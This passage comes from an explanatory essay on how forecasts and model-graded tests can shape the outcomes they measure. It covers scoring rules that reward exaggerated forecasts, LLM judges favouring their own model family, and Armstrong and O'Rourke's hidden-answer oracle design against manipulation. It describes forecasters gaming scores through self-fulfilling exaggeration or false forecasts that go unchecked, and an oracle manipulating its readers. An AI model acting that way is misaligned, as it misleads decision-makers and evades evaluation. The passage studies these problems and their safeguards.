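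| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.240 |

The honest forecast is 60 per cent, but 80 per cent gets the best score. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, and the uncertainty of the event itself. When the AI forecasts 80 per cent instead of 60, the first part grows from zero to 0.014, but the second falls from 0.240 to 0.218 because a run becomes more likely. A small exaggeration adds very little to the first part, because the gap is squared, but it reduces the second roughly in proportion to its size. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at an extreme. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the reported probabilities were on average 0.10 away from the true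 ones, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists.

For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, but no proper rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the stakes become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a two-outcome model with audits.

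Retraining avoids the problem because it treats the outcomes of the last forecast as fixed, so the AI is never rewarded for making a run more likely. A forecast of 80 per cent leads to 68, then to 63, and eventually to the accurate figure of 60. But an accurate forecast can still do damage, since publishing a forecast of zero would have lowered the chance of a run to 36 per cent.

A forecaster can also predict the outcome separately for each action people might take. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, a prediction for a given action doesn't change the outcome of that action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a correct forecast then always exists, but that the forecaster has a new way to cheat. In their example, one option succeeds half the time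 and another a quarter of the time, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker picks the second, which is easier to predict, and the error drops to 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because nobody tries the first option.

### Models that grade their own relatives

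Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other language models, because human graders are slow and expensive. The score then depends on the grading model as well as on the answers, and a grading model may give higher scores to models from its own family.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of openly available models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No model graded its own answers.

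Awuni and colleagues measured how much AI judges favour their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen favoured itself by 16 percentage points and Yi showed no bias, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers compared judges, Gemma's answers got 54.3 per cent support from the Gemma judge and 45.9 per cent on average from the other three. All four families had such an advantage, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard.

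Familiarity may explain part of the advantage. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues caution that the adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity is a cause.

Other evidence is mixed.

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges do not.
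- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured advantages of only 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text, and found a preference within the family in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.
- *UDA* (2025) looked at how judges rate their own answers and found differences from −38 to +90 per cent, so some judges mark themselves down.

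Family preference therefore seems common but not universal. Most models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

This bias differs from a loop through the world, because a judge's verdict doesn't change the answer it grades. Repeating the test leaves the bias about the same size, whereas a patrol adds records that affect the next forecast. A closer parallel in policing is an officer who writes up more offences in one district than another. The bias could become a loop if a developer trained a model on a related judge's verdicts and then used it as the next judge. Awuni and colleagues studied only a fixed panel, so their results don't show whether the advantage would grow.

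### The cost of an uncorrupted test

One safeguard is to score a system only on predictions that nobody saw. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an "oracle", an AI that does nothing except answer questions. They worry that a very capable oracle could manipulate its readers through its answers. In their design, a random process occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this works because nothing that happens after people read an answer affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them.

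The main drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors saw a forecast, a company's profit became the sum of 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 once investors read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on those that investors read.

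Learning is also slow, because only hidden cases produce feedback. If the system hides one answer in 100 and needs 1,000 scored cases, people must ask it 100,000 questions. Some questions also require action even when the answer is hidden. For example, doctors have to give a treatment to someone to find out whether it works. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle that simulates the hidden cases when it plans its answers. Real answers would not have to be hidden, but the oracle would depend on how well its internal model predicts an outcome that nobody checks.

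A hospital needs to know whether patients do better when doctors use a model's forecasts. Cases where the forecast is hidden from doctors can't show this, because they only test whether the forecast is right when nobody uses it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors get the model and the rest do not. Comparing survival before and after deployment is cheaper but less reliable, because other treatments and policies may change at the same time.

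In the invented cancer example, six-month survival is 50 per cent without the model and 40 per cent with it. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 385 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Randomising doctors takes more patients, because those who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, each group would need about 750. About 75 more patients in the model's group would then die within six months than if the model had not been used, although the trial could stop early. Without a trial, the centre would expose all its patients to the same risk and might never discover the harm.

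Decision-makers can also randomise their choices. Boeken and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to choose every option with some known probability and divide each score by that probability, much as a department can weight discoveries by its patrol probabilities. A false forecast about an unpopular option is then penalised, because the decision-maker occasionally chooses that option. In the paper's example, if the decision-maker picks the worse option one time in ten, the average chance of success falls from 50 to 47.5 per cent. Boeken and colleagues' own method avoids this loss by estimating the uncertainty of the event and removing it from the score, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. But it needs at least two outcomes for each action that people take under the same forecast, which a one-off event such as a bank run can't provide.

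For model-graded tests, independent measurement usually means human graders. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" that stand in for an answer's true quality, to separate a judge's preference for its own work from real merit. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 266 pairs. Accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the family advantage, but such noisy labels could miss small differences in quality.

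A less expensive option is to use several judges and take a majority vote, as the story-feedback study does. This helps if the judges have different biases, but not if they share one. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges reversed their verdict in 55 per cent of cases when the order of the two answers was switched. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this order bias, but it doubles the number of judgements and turns every reversal into a tie, which discards information about the answers.

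Using human graders for a whole leaderboard would be expensive. The median gap between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten is 1.09 percentage points. To tell apart two models that differ by one point, a developer would need roughly 20,000 human comparisons of each model with a common baseline.
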